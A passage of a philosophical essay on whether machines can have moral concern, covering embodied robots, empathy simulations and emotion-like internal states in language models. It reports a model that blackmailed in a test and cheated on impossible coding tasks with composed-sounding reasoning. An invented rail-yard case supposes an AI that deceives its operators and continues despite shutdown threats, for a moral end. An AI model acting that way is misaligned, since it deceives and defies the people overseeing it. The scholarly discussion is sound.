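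Coeckelbergh is right that nobody checks a friend's brain before believing her. But appearances are useful evidence only if they are hard to fake, and language models can easily imitate sorrow because they learned to write from billions of sincere expressions of it. Post-training can also make their answers sound warm or cold. If "appearance" includes what a system does over years, even when this interferes with its other aims, his view is close to the functional one. If it means only tone of voice, Major Trapp appeared to care about the Jews of Józefów, because his voice choked as he told his men to kill them.

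### Giving a machine something to lose

If machines cannot care because nothing matters to them, engineers could try to build a machine to which something matters. In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed robots that would have to keep themselves in working order, as living bodies regulate their temperature and fluids. The robots would have soft, sensor-filled skins that could tear. Damasio has long argued that feelings come from the body's regulation of itself, so the two hoped that a machine with a vulnerable body might develop something equivalent to feelings.

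Four years later Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to empathy. They worried that an AI that can work out what people feel without sharing any of it will act like a sociopath. They proposed a machine that first learns to look after its own vulnerable body, then uses what it has learned to predict the states of others, so that harm to them registers as something like harm to itself. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good*, had already argued that a machine moral agent would need a physical body, the ability to learn, "empathy in action" and an orientation towards the good.

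Coeckelbergh (2010), in *Artificial companions*, argues that people will feel empathy for a robot only if it mirrors human vulnerabilities. A robot can look vulnerable without being so. The resemblance might make it a good companion, but it would lead people to care about the robot without giving the robot any concern of its own.

In 2024 Naoto Yoshida and Man tried part of the idea in simulation. Their agents had to maintain their own energy and could help a partner that was running low. Some agents could observe the partner's state. Others had their own state tied to the partner's, so its distress lowered their well-being too. Helping emerged only in agents with this tie.

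An invented example shows why. Suppose an agent acts to keep its distress as low as possible, where

distress = own need + c × partner's need

and c is the strength of the tie. The agent has no need of its own and the partner's is 8. Sharing food would raise the agent's need to 2 and lower the partner's to 3. Without a tie (c = 0), sharing raises the agent's distress from 0 to 2, so it keeps the food. With c = 0.5, keeping the food gives a distress of 0.5 × 8 = 4, and sharing it gives 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, so it shares.

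If the agent can look away, it can break the link between its own distress and its partner's need. Its distress then falls to 0, which is better for it than sharing, and the partner starves. The agent is like the guard who walks to the end of the platform so that he can't hear the prisoners. Yoshida and Man's agents could not break this link, and Batson's experiment suggests that such a link is closer to distress than to concern. To get concern, the designers would need an agent that kept paying attention to its partner's need when it was free to ignore it.

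The atrocity record gives another reason for doubt, because every perpetrator in it had a body that could suffer. The policemen at Józefów knew what pain was, and they kept shooting partly out of fear for themselves and their standing. This is consistent with Véliz's view, since she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, and thinks that emotions such as guilt and compassion may be necessary too. A machine with something to lose could also acquire reasons to harm whoever threatened it. If the project succeeded, it would have created beings that can suffer. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create such beings or knowingly risks doing so.

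### Emotion-like states in language models

Language models have no bodies that can be injured, but researchers have found states in them that work somewhat like emotions. In 2025 Ala Tak and colleagues located the parts of several open models that infer what a person in a text probably feels. Altering a model's internal estimate of factors such as who was responsible for an event changed the emotion it inferred, as psychological theory predicts. Later that year Chenxi Wang and colleagues traced the components that make a model express an emotion, and adjusted them to make it sound angry or sad without prompting it to.

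Tak's team studied how models recognize emotions and Wang's team studied how they display them, but a psychopath may be good at both. An Anthropic study from April 2026 is more relevant to concern because it looked at decisions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They then looked for these patterns in other contexts, including messages from a user who mentioned taking a painkiller. As the researchers raised the stated dose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

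The patterns also influenced what the model did. In a blackmail test like the one Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4, an early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased blackmail, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, more "desperate" activity led to more cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning sounded composed.

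This is good evidence that something in the model represents desperation and pushes its behaviour in the direction that desperation pushes people. The painkiller result is the most relevant here because the danger was to somebody else. But the "afraid" pattern came from stories about frightened characters, and it may indicate only that the conversation has become one in which people are usually afraid. The patterns also mostly followed the current passage, including its characters' feelings, and did not persist like a mood, so a brief activation of the "afraid" pattern is at most one part of a lasting concern.

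A better test would use text that gives no hint of how to feel. Researchers could give a model a timetable showing that sealed wagons full of people stand in a siding for nine hours in July, and check whether the pattern rises as it did for the overdose. Danziger's patients would probably find this part of the test hard. If the pattern did rise, researchers could suppress it and see whether the model became less likely to mention the people's need for water.

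None of this would establish that the model feels anything. Its own reports are weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who had them, and developers train it in how to answer such questions. John Searle, a critic of the idea that computers can think, used to say that nobody expects a simulated storm to leave them wet. But a computer that simulates addition really does add. Someone who thinks feeling is like the storm, perhaps because it depends on a living body, won't count any pattern inside a computer as evidence of feeling. Someone who thinks it is like addition will count the patterns as some evidence, though a model has only a few of the functions that feelings have in people. Concern could also be like addition even if feeling is like the storm, in which case a model might care about victims without feeling anything.

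### Three cases at a railway yard

Three invented cases test these views further. All are set in a rail yard where a train of prisoners is waiting to leave for a camp.

In the first case, a computer system that feels nothing runs the rail yard. It falsely reports a brake fault, has hoses run to the wagons, and sends the guards to the wrong platform while people climb out. It continues when the operators threaten to shut it down, and later looks for news of the people who escaped.

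The second yard has a system that does feel. Reading the passenger list causes it great distress. It sends the train off on time.

In the third yard a clerk has to stamp the papers. She has never felt sorry for anyone, but she believes that nobody may ship people like freight. She refuses and loses her job.

| What concern requires | System that protects and feels nothing | System that feels and sends the train | Clerk without empathy |
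|---|---|---|---|
| Having felt pain or pleasure | No concern | Possible, if it has whatever else is needed | Possible |
| Acting for moral reasons | No concern, if machines cannot have reasons | No sign of concern | Concern, if her reason is the prisoners |
| A life open to remorse | No concern | Possible only with a humanlike life | Possible |
| Doing what concern does | Concern | No concern, or very little | Concern, if her principle is about the prisoners |
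| Appearing to care | Concern, if its conduct counts as appearance | Concern, if its distress shows and tone is enough | Doubtful |

The second system is a problem for anyone who treats feeling as the main part of caring. It was distressed about the prisoners, but its distress did not lead it to help them. Unlike a paralysed man who watches a child drown, and who may care desperately about her, the system was able to act, because it could have held the train. It still meets Véliz's condition for being a candidate, so some other condition has to rule it out.

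The clerk shows that a person can manage with little or no empathy. Kant thought that a man who was cold by temperament and helped others from duty showed more moral worth than one who enjoyed helping. To test whether the clerk is concerned for the prisoners or only for the rule, someone could tell her that a higher authority has found an exception to it. If she asks who is on the train, she has some concern for them. Jeanette Kennett defended moral agents of this kind in 2002, using autistic people as her example. The example was a poor one, because other researchers, cited by Semler, think that autistic people share others' feelings readily and have more trouble working out what those feelings are. Véliz can accept the clerk as a moral agent in any case, because the clerk has presumably felt pain.

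So the views disagree about the first system. Suppose its makers added feeling and it behaved exactly as before. Véliz would have to say that it had only now become capable of caring about the prisoners, while a functionalist would say that it had cared all along. The prisoners would get the same water and open doors either way. The added feeling would matter to the machine, since shutting it down might now wrong it, and perhaps to anyone who wanted to thank it.

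Defining moral concern as a disposition to be moved by what happens to others, for their sake, does not settle whether the first system has it. If "moved" means that their fate changes what the system attends to and does, then the system has moral concern. If it means that their fate hurts the system, then the system lacks moral concern by definition, and we would need another word for what it has. None of the arguments shows that such a machine is impossible. But the case assumes that the system noticed what was wrong with the train, which is the hardest part. People often notice because they imagine the heat in the wagon, and a machine that felt nothing would need another way of noticing that worked as well when the paperwork mentioned only a delay.
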